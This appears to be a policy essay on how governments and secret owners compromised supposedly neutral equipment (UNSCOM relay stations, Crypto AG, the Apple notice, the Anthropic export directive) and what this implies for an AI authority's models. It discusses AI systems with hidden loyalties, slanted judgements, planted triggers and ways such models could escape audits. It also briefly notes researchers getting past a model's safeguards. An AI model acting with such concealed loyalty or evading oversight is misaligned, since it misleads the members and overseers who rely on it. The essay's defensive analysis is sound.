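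Amorim's panel reported on 27 March, less than four weeks after the article about the antennas. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* pointed out that 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the nuclear agency. Duelfer was one of them. The panel advised the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to limit its use of "cost-free" personnel, whose governments pay them. It also called for proper specifications for all monitoring equipment, including its power units, for qualified staff to maintain it, and for the independent purchase of new technology. The panel said that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none back, and that nobody should use the monitoring system for any other purpose.

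The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France and Russia withheld their support, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *More Preparations Without Progress for UNMOVIC* (2000). Most of the new staff would be UN employees, subject to Article 100's ban on instructions from governments. Voice of America's *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections* (Ardery, 2000) described this rule as an answer to Iraqi complaints about spying. Experts paid by their governments could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Iraqi oil sales funded the commission, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so it depended less on donors for salaries.

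These rules would have made this particular American operation much harder. It needed a team that the United States chose, that could travel to the stations repeatedly, and that nobody at UNSCOM could supervise. Under the United Nations plan, a division of UNMOVIC would install and maintain all equipment. An engineer in that division would have answered to a UN superior who could demand to know what each part was for and whom Washington could not recall so easily. That superior could also have compared the stations with written specifications.

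But a determined government could have found a way around each rule. An intelligence officer can apply for a UN job and sign a UN contract, and Article 100 has no effect until somebody catches him breaking it. The chairman could still approve loaned experts, and Ekeus would have had good reason to do so, because the camera links were useful and the Americans knew how to build them. UNMOVIC's plan allowed it to obtain equipment with the help of governments as well as through the UN's purchasing offices, so a government could have delivered stations with the antennas already inside. Buying from a company would not have removed the risk either, because intelligence services can own companies. Two of them secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

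The reform's main weakness was that it dealt mostly with people. Neither document required an independent engineer to open the equipment and look for functions that UNSCOM or its successor had not ordered. Even so, the rules would have made discovery more likely, and US officials said they considered the risk of discovery when they decided to go ahead.

### The African Union's headquarters

A similar story, with much weaker evidence, concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China built the headquarters, which opened in 2012, and paid the $200 million cost. On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computer system had been sending data to China for five years.

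*How China spied on the African Union's computers* (Mail & Guardian, 2018), which relayed Le Monde's investigation, reports that African Union technicians noticed in January 2017 that network traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was almost empty. They traced the data, some of it confidential, to servers in Shanghai. The African Union then bought its own servers and began to encrypt its communications. It also declined a Chinese offer to configure the new machines, according to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*. In July 2017, experts from Algeria and Ethiopia searched the building, and Le Monde reported that they found microphones in desks and walls.

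The African Union kept the discovery to itself for a year, according to Le Monde's account as cited in De Tomas Colatin's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*. After Le Monde published its report, both China and the African Union denied it. China's ambassador to the organisation called the report "preposterous and absurd", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union's commission, first said that he had seen no evidence of espionage in the building. In February he called the allegations totally false at a press conference in Beijing, with the Chinese foreign minister beside him. He argued that the organisation doesn't handle secret defence files and that China would have no interest in spying on it, according to Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018).

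Faki's argument about motive doesn't explain the traffic, and he had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with the government that had paid for his office. But Le Monde relied on anonymous sources inside the African Union, while the people who denied its report gave their names. The timing of the traffic proves little by itself, since administrators often schedule backups at night. Copies going to Shanghai without the owner's knowledge would be harder to excuse, and microphones in the desks harder still. Outsiders could settle the matter only with the server logs, which belong to the African Union, and it denies that anything happened.

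The African Union had new servers, but in January 2020 it learned that somebody had been diverting footage from its headquarters' security cameras. The suspect was a hacking group allegedly based in China, according to *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database maintained by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. Nobody has established whether the two cases are connected.

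### From relay stations to AI systems

An AI system could hide a second function in the same way as the relay stations, by performing the first one well. It would need no extra part, because the skill that lets a model draft an honest inspection report also lets it draft a slanted one, so an inspector has no equivalent of the surplus antenna to look for. Ekeus could argue that Iraqi technicians would have found anything that didn't belong in a relay station, because a technician can say what each component of a radio is for. Nobody can yet do the same for the weights of a large model. However, an authority could give exact copies of a model to several teams of examiners in different countries at once, while only a few people could ever have reached a station on an Iraqi hilltop.

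Updates to an AI model are comparable to the maintenance trips, except that a supplier with permission to make them can change the model's behaviour without sending anyone. UNSCOM's director of operations at least knew that engineers kept turning up and could ask what they were doing.

Both reported operations collected information and sent it out, which produced the radio bursts in Iraq and the midnight data traffic in Addis Ababa. By watching its network, an authority could likewise catch an AI system that copied its records to a member government. That monitoring could not catch a biased assessment, because the assessment goes to its intended readers by the normal route.

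The hidden equipment also left UNSCOM's findings about Iraqi factories as reliable as before, since nobody has claimed that the Americans altered the camera pictures. It exposed Iraq's secrets and damaged the commission's reputation. If an authority found that its AI system had been ranking inspection sites in one member's favour, it would also have to work out which of its past findings to throw away.

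The interception that UNSCOM requested may be the closer parallel, even though the commission's leaders knew about it. UNSCOM handed over material that it couldn't read, and a more capable partner decided what to return. An authority that sent its inspection records to a model on a supplier's servers would be in much the same position. A visit like the one to the NSA would help little, because the authority would already have the raw records. To find out whether the model had left something out, the authority's own analysts would have to work through a sample of the records without the model's help.

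## Crypto AG, a neutral supplier owned by two intelligence services

An authority that didn't want a great power's technicians in its server room could buy from a company in a small neutral country. Many governments made that choice when they bought cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Crypto AG, in the Swiss canton of Zug, was one of the leading makers. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it.

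The Washington Post and the public broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland revealed this in February 2020, using leaked internal histories of the operation. CIA officers considered the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The Control Delegation (GPDel), a six-member body of the Swiss parliament that oversees the country's intelligence services, then opened an inquiry. It questioned 32 current and former officials and obtained the CIA's history, according to its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The delegation had no doubt that the history was authentic, although it found mistakes in the account of Switzerland. The main facts are therefore much better established than those about the hidden antennas in Iraq, which still rest on unnamed sources.

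### How the agencies came to own the company

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made a fortune in the Second World War by licensing a cipher machine to the US Army. He later moved his business to Switzerland for commercial reasons. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, Swedish intelligence would not approve sales to countries such as Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt, Swedish taxes were high, and Switzerland had fewer export restrictions. The museum's curators advised the journalists on technical matters.

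American codebreakers worried that his new machines would be too hard to break. In January 1950 William Friedman, a US government cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin, proposed that Hagelin sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the strong ones, in return for $700,000. Friedman's superiors turned the deal down because they didn't trust Hagelin, but he behaved as if they had accepted and went on telling them about his customers. Over the next few years this became an unwritten understanding, though Hagelin didn't always keep to it. In 1957, when unsold machines were piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new model to countries on the forbidden list.

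If the intelligence services owned Crypto AG, they would not have to rely on Hagelin's good will. The BND bought the company on 4 June 1970 and transferred half the shares to the CIA eight days later. The new owners were easy to hide because Hagelin had already set up a structure in Liechtenstein to reduce his taxes. It used bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, and a law firm that did not discuss its clients' affairs handled any questions.

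The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, according to the GPDel, while Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA kept the company until its break-up in 2018. The leaked CIA history ends in 1995, so the later years are less well documented. But the GPDel established that, after 2001, Swiss intelligence could get reliable technical details about the company's weak machines only because the Americans agreed.

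The Washington Post counted more than 120 governments among Crypto AG's customers, and Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, writes of more than 100 nations. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives "over sixty countries", including Argentina, Egypt, Greece, India, Italy, Iran and Libya. This lower figure may cover only the customers that the leaked papers identify. Greece and Italy were NATO allies of both owners.

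### Why the customers' checks missed it

A typical cipher machine generates a long stream of characters that looks random and combines it with the message. The recipient sets an identical machine to the same secret key, generates the same stream and removes it from the encrypted text. An eavesdropper without the key should have to try every possible key.

Suppose a machine has 2⁸⁰ possible keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all. If the designer has built a hidden regularity into the stream, and anyone who knows about it has to test only 2⁴⁰ keys, the same computer would finish in less than 13 days. The numbers are only illustrative, but a machine with such a flaw is "weak" in the GPDel's sense, meaning that somebody can break its encryption with realistic effort.

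The NSA reportedly began in the 1950s by preparing alternative instruction manuals that led operators to choose easily broken settings. With other settings, the machine could still have protected its user. When electronics replaced gears and rotors in the 1960s, Hagelin's engineers lacked the skills to design the new algorithms, and the NSA offered to do it for them.

Customers could easily check that a message came out correctly at the other end, and could also check that the scrambled text looked random, but a rigged machine would pass both tests. Finding the weakness required codebreakers who could analyse the algorithm itself, and many customers had none. Dover and Aldrich write in *Cryptography and the Global South* that historians are only now appreciating how far the Global South was the main battleground of Cold War espionage. The poorer member states of an AI authority would have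 the same problem, since few of them could examine a large model on their own.

Asking other customers would not have helped either. Crypto AG made strong machines as well as weak ones, and the GPDel is satisfied that it never sold a weak one to the Swiss government. If a foreign buyer had asked Swiss officials whether their own Crypto AG equipment was sound, they could honestly have said yes. An AI supplier could likewise give the customers with the best auditors a model with no hidden loyalty.

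### The warnings

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development went to the Swiss federal police through senior army officers he knew from his military service. He told the police, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it put weaknesses into machines for export.

The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. That took until 1982, by which time the police had shelved the idea of a criminal investigation. A year later the signals office reported that it could neither prove nor refute the allegation, even though it had the machine and a former insider's account of what was wrong with it. It could not rule out tampering because the machine's circuits differed from the description in the user manual. After that, the office concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used.

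Customers had their own reasons for suspicion. In April 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited Libyan messages to justify an air strike on Libya, and the Washington Post reported that American agencies had intercepted and decoded them. This showed that the United States could read Libyan cables, but not how, since a bribed clerk or a careless operator could have been responsible.

Iran, another customer, arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The arrest doesn't show that Iran had evidence. Only a few managers knew who owned the company, and nobody has shown that Bühler was one of them, so he probably had nothing to confess. He returned in January 1993, and Crypto AG dismissed him that spring. He and the press then began to accuse the company publicly.

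In 1994 the federal police investigated again, this time covering both the company's ownership and the alleged tampering. They questioned Bühler and 20 others, including current and former employees and directors. Only two could describe any tampering, while the others had heard rumours. The police also had hints that the company sold two grades of encryption, and they noticed that it was reluctant to name its owners. They traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In May 1995 they closed the inquiry, writing that they could not identify the true owners.

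The inquiry found too little evidence for a criminal case, which the police knew was a much weaker finding than innocence. But Crypto AG asked them for a letter summarising the results and received one in July 1997. Its sales department could use the letter to reassure customers. An AI supplier could use a clean result from a weak audit in the same way, so an authority would have to publish what its auditors had been able to examine along with what they found.

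### What Swiss intelligence knew

The police could have got the answer from another part of their own government. Swiss foreign intelligence had learned in the autumn of 1993 that the American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. But during the inquiry, Swiss foreign intelligence told the police that it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind the company.

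Swiss intelligence had a good reason to keep quiet. With the technical details of the weak machines and a list of their buyers, it could read some of the same traffic as the Americans. The GPDel knows of cases in which this greatly benefited the Swiss authorities and the army. It also thinks the arrangement helped protect the American operation, and that Switzerland therefore shares responsibility for what the company did.

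No defence minister before 2019 heard about this from the intelligence services. In March 1994 the head of foreign intelligence knew who owned the company, but his service left the owners out of the note it prepared for the minister. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused to accept a written briefing on the subject. A foreign government that asked Switzerland for an assurance about Crypto AG could therefore have received a sincere denial from a minister who had not been told.

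According to the GPDel, a state can't separate the ability to check cipher machines from the ability to exploit their flaws. This would create a conflict of interest for anyone inspecting an authority's AI systems for a member state. An inspector who found a planted trigger could report it, but his government might prefer to keep it secret and use it. An authority could reduce this temptation by having inspectors from rival states examine the same copy of the model and report their findings directly to all members.

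### Omnisec

A customer who lost confidence in Crypto AG might have switched to Omnisec, another Swiss company and one of its largest competitors. In November 2020 SRF reported that Omnisec had also sold manipulated equipment to foreign governments and had ties to US intelligence, according to Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices*. Omnisec split off from the equipment maker Gretag in 1987 and ceased operations around 2018. Courthouse News reported that it also sold faulty devices from its OC-500 series to several Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence service.

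The GPDel's report supports part of this. It mentions an unnamed Swiss manufacturer, other than Crypto AG, that sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large firms. The defence ministry closed the gaps once it learned of them. But the GPDel doesn't claim that a foreign service ordered the flaw, which could have been a design mistake. The public evidence for the American connection comes from SRF's sources and includes nothing comparable to the CIA's own history of Crypto AG.

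If SRF is right, a customer who switched companies would have got the same eavesdropper. Buying from several suppliers would help an authority only if nobody had compromised them all. The GPDel's members had some warning that the problem went beyond one firm, because in 2007 they received a fact sheet explaining that many makers of cipher equipment deliberately weakened what they sold to certain customers, at the urging of the United States and some of its allies. Nobody told them about Crypto AG until 2019.

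### The case for a neutral supplier, and against it

A neutral host state still has advantages. It belongs to no military alliance, so it would probably care less than a great power about how the authority ruled on a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, and the other members would fear it less. Swiss law also makes it a crime to use the country for prohibited spying on other states. The Swiss eventually investigated their own government and published much of what they found, which not every host state would do.

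A buyer who chooses a company for its neutral address learns something about the host government but very little about the company's owners. The GPDel considers suppliers of encryption technology an attractive target for foreign services, which may want a Swiss company as cover because other countries see no threat in Switzerland. Swiss law as it stood in 2020 also allowed Swiss intelligence to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information abroad, in which case the foreign service would not be committing the crime of prohibited spying.

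The GPDel's advice to its own government counts against relying on a neutral supplier. It concluded that Switzerland could get secure cipher equipment only from companies that develop and build it in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. The government knew these companies well, could test their machines and could sometimes influence the design. The GPDel thought the government had almost no influence over foreign suppliers. An international authority has no domestic industry, so every supplier would be foreign to it, including the neutral ones.

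A neutral location gives some protection against a host government with a strong interest in the authority's decisions, but almost none against a secret owner. It could do harm if member states treated it as a reason to inspect less. An authority would do better to copy what the Swiss did for their own machines, by employing specialists who can test the product and signing a contract that lets them work inside the company while it builds the system.

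### An AI company in a neutral country

If an authority buys its AI system from a company in such a country, a foreign state could influence the product in four ways that have parallels at Crypto AG.

| Point of influence | At Crypto AG | At an AI company | What an authority could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Bearer shares held through Liechtenstein | Shareholders, lenders and whoever provides the computing power | Who the declared owners are and where the money came from |
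| **Staff** | A few managers who knew, and many employees who didn't | The engineers who control the training data and the final weights | Who has access, and what former employees say in confidence |
| **Design advice** | Algorithms and manuals from the NSA | A base model, training data or technical help from abroad | Who contributed what, but much less easily what effect it had |
| **Updates** | New models with new algorithms | New weights, perhaps every few weeks | Whether the system in use is the approved copy |

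Ownership would be the cheapest thing to check, and Crypto AG would have failed because it wouldn't say who owned it. An authority could exclude any bidder that refused to answer, but it would have more trouble with one that gave a false answer. A plan from about 1959, which fell through, would have had the CIA buy Crypto AG through a company set up by a German businessman, who would have appeared to be the owner. An authority would therefore need to trace the purchase money as well as read the share register.

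Staff were the best source of information about Crypto AG, since the former head of research knew the whole story in 1977. He told one government, which did little with it and warned none of the customers. An authority could offer engineers a confidential channel that reaches all its members at once. Interviews may reveal little, however, since 19 of the 21 people questioned in 1994 had no first-hand knowledge of tampering.

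The third route seems the most dangerous for an AI company in a small country. Hagelin accepted the NSA's designs because his own engineers couldn't keep up with the technology. A company with far fewer chips and researchers than the American and Chinese leaders would face similar pressure to build on another company's model or train on text that such a model had produced. Its managers could be honest and still deliver a hidden loyalty that came with the base model. An authority should demand a full list of the outside models and model-written text used, but the Swiss experience suggests that even specialists who know where to look may be unable to judge what each one does.

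Updates would make the specialists' job harder. The Swiss signals office took four years, from its first recommendation in 1979 to its report in 1983, to reach an inconclusive verdict on a single machine. An AI supplier could replace its model dozens of times in that period. The authority would have to hold its own copy of the weights and decide when to adopt a new version, even though its system would sometimes be out of date.

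## Governments that give orders to suppliers

The CIA and the BND had to buy Crypto AG before they could control what it sold. A government with legal power over a supplier can send it an order instead, and some governments can also forbid the supplier from telling its customers. Since the start of 2025, Britain has ordered Apple to keep some of its customers' stored data readable, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has lost his Microsoft email account because of American sanctions, and the US government has barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models.

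These cases involve different powers, although people often cite them together as warnings against relying on foreign technology. Only the power to change whom a system serves could create a hidden loyalty, because users notice when a government cuts a system off.

### The British notice to Apple

Apple's iCloud service stores backups, photos and other files for owners of its devices. By default, Apple keeps a copy of the decryption keys, so it can help a customer who has lost a phone and give the police readable data when they bring a warrant. Customers can choose a stricter setting, Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the keys with the user alone. Apple can then truthfully reply to a warrant that it can't read the data, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal*.

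On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give these notices to companies that carry or store communications. A notice obliges a company to be able to carry out warrants, and can require it to remove encryption that it has applied itself. The police and the intelligence agencies still need a warrant to read anything. According to press reports summarised by the judges in the later court case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), Apple had to remain able to access its users' data in decrypted form so that intelligence agencies could have it.

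The secrecy comes from a separate provision, section 255, which forbids a company that receives a notice, and everyone who works for it, to disclose the notice's existence or contents to any other person without the Home Secretary's permission. It makes no exception for customers. Together, the two sections allow a minister to make a company weaken a product without telling the people who use it. The ordinary reason for the secrecy is that criminals would switch services if they knew which ones the police could read. But the rule applies in the same way when the customer is a foreign ministry or an international organisation.

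Before giving a company a notice, the Home Secretary must consult it and be satisfied that the demand is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, which involves a technical board with members from industry and the agencies. It can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. Nobody in this process has the job of representing the company's customers in other countries. Australia, which, like Britain, would be a founding member under MacAskill's plan, has had a similar law since 2018.

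Later in February, Apple openly stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and told existing users that they would have to switch it off. It said that it had never built a backdoor or master key to any of its products and never would. (A backdoor here is a way for someone other than the user to read encrypted data.) Apple did not say why it was withdrawing the feature, and The Record pointed out that if a notice was the reason, Apple would not have been allowed to say so. British customers got no explanation, but they knew that their protection was weaker.

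The Home Office tried to keep even the lawsuit secret by asking the tribunal to leave a hearing on 14 March 2025 out of its public listings. The judges refused and in April named the parties, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy*. Diplomacy seems to have changed the government's position more than the lawsuit did. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to American citizens' data. Later that month a court filing indicated that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* describes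 as limited to British users.

The government had still not officially confirmed that there was a notice. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, decided that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about one, according to ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). By then the tribunal had dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July. The Home Secretary's evidence was that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied a notice, and that an investigation of the press reports had identified no government source, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

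The judges were not persuaded, and on 19 November 2026, about 22 months after the reported date of the first notice, they confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a trial in the first half of 2027. The contents remain officially secret, and Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain.

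The Home Secretary can permit disclosure to some people and not others. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress. If a supplier to an authority received a notice, one member government might know all about it without the authority's director knowing.

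This notice is the closest public precedent for a state creating something like a hidden loyalty by legal order. It required a company to make its product serve a government as well as its customers, and the law forbade the company to tell those customers. A notice can only require help with surveillance, though. It might oblige an AI supplier to keep an authority's requests readable for British intelligence, if the law covers that kind of company, but it could not require the supplier to make a model recommend fewer inspections of British sites.

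No government is publicly known to have ordered a supplier to slant a system's judgements in that way, but some laws are broad enough to raise the question of whether one could. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Outsiders don't know how far the government would take this.

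The Apple notice is also the one that leaked. Computer Weekly noted in 2025 that nobody had ever publicly appealed against such a notice, though companies might have done so in secret, so the public can't tell how many others have received one and complied. Because Apple's software runs on its customers' own phones, researchers can take it apart and look for changes. They can't do this with an AI system that runs on the supplier's servers.

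### The International Criminal Court's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague prosecutes individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The United States has never joined it. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which froze the American assets of anyone on an attached list and prohibited Americans from providing them with funds, goods or services. At first the only person on the list was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan.

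In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped providing services to the court. Both accounts can be true, since Khan lost his account while the court kept its software. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether the company or the court disconnected him, but the sanctions were the reason in either case. As far as anyone has reported, no official had to write to Microsoft about Khan, because the sanctions order already applied to every American company.

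The case shows that a government can get one official of an international body cut off while his colleagues keep working. The United States later sanctioned judges too, and one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts. In an authority, sanctions on one inspector could shut her out of the AI system just before she was due to report on a site. Nobody has suggested that Microsoft altered what its software did for the rest of the court, so the episode is not evidence that a government can change whom a system serves.

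In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Anyone can read its code, and the court could keep using it if the company withdrew. The court would still depend on a supplier controlled by one state, though Germany is a member of the court and much friendlier to it than the United States is.

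An AI authority could not easily make the same move. Word processors are an old technology with adequate free substitutes, but freely downloadable AI models generally trail the best closed ones, and nobody can read their weights the way they could read openDesk's code.

### The American directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no way to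 check nationality. Amazon's cloud service also revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive came as a private letter, but Anthropic was free to announce it and did so the same evening.

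The two sides disagreed about whether the reason was good enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

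That account comes from a company with a product to defend, but the Commerce Department's letter gave no details to compare it with. Anthropic complained in its statement that officials had offered only verbal evidence (reprinted in Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*).

Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. No published evidence shows that this dispute led to the directive. But an authority that relied on either model could not have known whether it had lost its system for security reasons or because of the supplier's dispute with its own government.

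American users regained access first. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". In Fortune, Bove (2026) paraphrased this as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That paraphrase would alarm a foreign customer much more than the original, which more naturally refers to agreement among government departments. No published evidence suggests that anyone asked for a model that favoured the United States.

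Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard, however. Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for joint research.

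The directive shows only that a government can cut off a system, and what followed shows how that power can give it influence over the system that comes back. In this case Anthropic described the change publicly, and the change had a plausible safety purpose. But a government could ask for a change with a worse purpose in the same way, in private talks with a company that is losing customers every day, and the company would not have to mention it in the announcement afterward.

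am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that during the suspension, new sessions in Anthropic's own products went to Opus 4.8 or to the user's default model. Direct requests to Fable 5 failed. Members of an authority that had spent months examining one model would not want another to take over its work automatically, so the authority's contract should require the system to stop if the examined model becomes unavailable.

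### What a treaty could offer

An authority's members could try to protect it by making its systems immune from national orders, by requiring states and suppliers to disclose such orders, or by giving the authority its own copy of the weights. Each measure would have helped in some of the three cases if the customer had been an authority with a clause providing for it.

| | British notice to Apple | Sanctions on the court's prosecutor | US directive to Anthropic |
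|---|---|---|---|
| **Immunity from national orders** | Britain could not lawfully have applied the notice to the authority's data | The US would have had to exempt the authority's staff, but only if it had joined the treaty | The US would have had to exempt the authority from the export controls |
| **Duty to disclose orders** | The authority would have learned of the notice without a leak, if Britain or the supplier had obeyed | Little difference, because the sanctions were public | Little difference, because Anthropic announced the directive |
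| **Authority's own copy of the weights** | The supplier would have held no requests or records to hand over | The official could have gone on using the system | The model could have kept running, unless the controls also covered the copy |

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN's property and assets from search, confiscation and any other interference by governments, courts or legislatures, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. An authority with the same clause could argue that a national order to a cloud company doesn't apply to the authority's files on that company's servers. But a model that the authority only licenses belongs to the supplier, so the authority's treaty would also have to cover what suppliers do while they carry out its contract.

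Immunity binds only the states that accept it. The United States has joined neither the court nor the treaty that protects its officials. Even in member states, a company tends to obey whichever government can punish it most. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with them, but many of the large ones left Iran anyway. British courts do not apply a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law, so an authority would need its members to change their surveillance and export laws before it signed any contracts.

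A government may be able to influence a supplier without giving an order. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. An immunity clause that mentioned only orders would not cover such requests. A broader clause could follow Article 100 of the UN Charter, in which states promise not to seek to influence UN officials, and forbid any attempt to influence a supplier's work for the authority. To enforce it, the authority would have to find out about private conversations.

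**Disclosure.** Immunity from an order is of little use to an authority that doesn't know the order exists. British law already lets the Home Secretary permit a company to disclose a notice, so Britain could promise in the treaty to give that permission whenever a notice affected the authority's systems. States would probably refuse to have such orders published, but they might accept a small panel of judges from several member states who would receive the orders in confidence and could tell the authority to stop using a system without saying why.

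The Investigatory Powers Tribunal works in a similar way. It heard part of the Apple case without the campaign groups and part without either the groups or Apple, and it instructed a lawyer to argue on behalf of those who were absent.

A state that intended to break the treaty would not report its own order, so the duty to report would have to fall on the supplier as well. The supplier would have to either breach its contract with the authority or break the law at home, and its employees could face the same choice. The contract could instead require the supplier to declare every month that it had received no secret order, so that a missing declaration would serve as a warning. Privacy campaigners call this a warrant canary. Since Section 255 forbids disclosing even the existence of a notice, a British court might well decide that a missing declaration was a disclosure.

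Britain's conduct in the Apple case gives some idea of how a government would treat a duty to disclose. In September 2026 it was still refusing to confirm a notice that newspapers had been describing for 19 months. The members could therefore infer very little from the absence of a report. A disclosure clause would still probably deter officials who worry about having to lie to a panel of foreign judges, and it would give a reluctant supplier a legal argument for refusing an order.

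**Copies of the weights.** An authority with its own copy of a model such as Fable 5, on its own machines, could have kept using it through the June suspension. It could also compare later versions with the one its members approved. But a government could try to extend its controls to the copy. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions, it wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Export rules in this form can still apply to a technology after it has left the country. A member state that hosted the servers could refuse to enforce them, but American staff and American maintenance companies would have to obey.

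Suppliers and their governments might also refuse to hand over the weights. The Commerce Department didn't want foreigners to use Fable 5 even through a service that Anthropic could monitor and switch off, and Anthropic couldn't do either with a copy in a foreign building. Splitting the decryption key among the founders, as MacAskill proposes, would protect a stored copy but not one the authority ran every day.

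A copy also goes out of date. The authority could run last year's model safely on its own machines while the data centres it was supposed to inspect used newer ones, perhaps to hide what they were doing. The authority would eventually need a new version, and a government that had been unable to cut off the old one could then try to influence its replacement.

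## Signs of favouritism in Grok and DeepSeek

At least two widely used models have favoured somebody without their makers announcing it, though no government is known to have ordered this. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. Later that year a security firm reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Nobody has shown that either tendency was planted deliberately. Outsiders had to guess at the cause from the models' behaviour, as an authority's auditors would.

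### Grok and Musk's opinions

In *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reports asking Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible log showed that it searched for Musk's stance, then searched X, Musk's social network, for posts from Musk's account only. The log included the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel".

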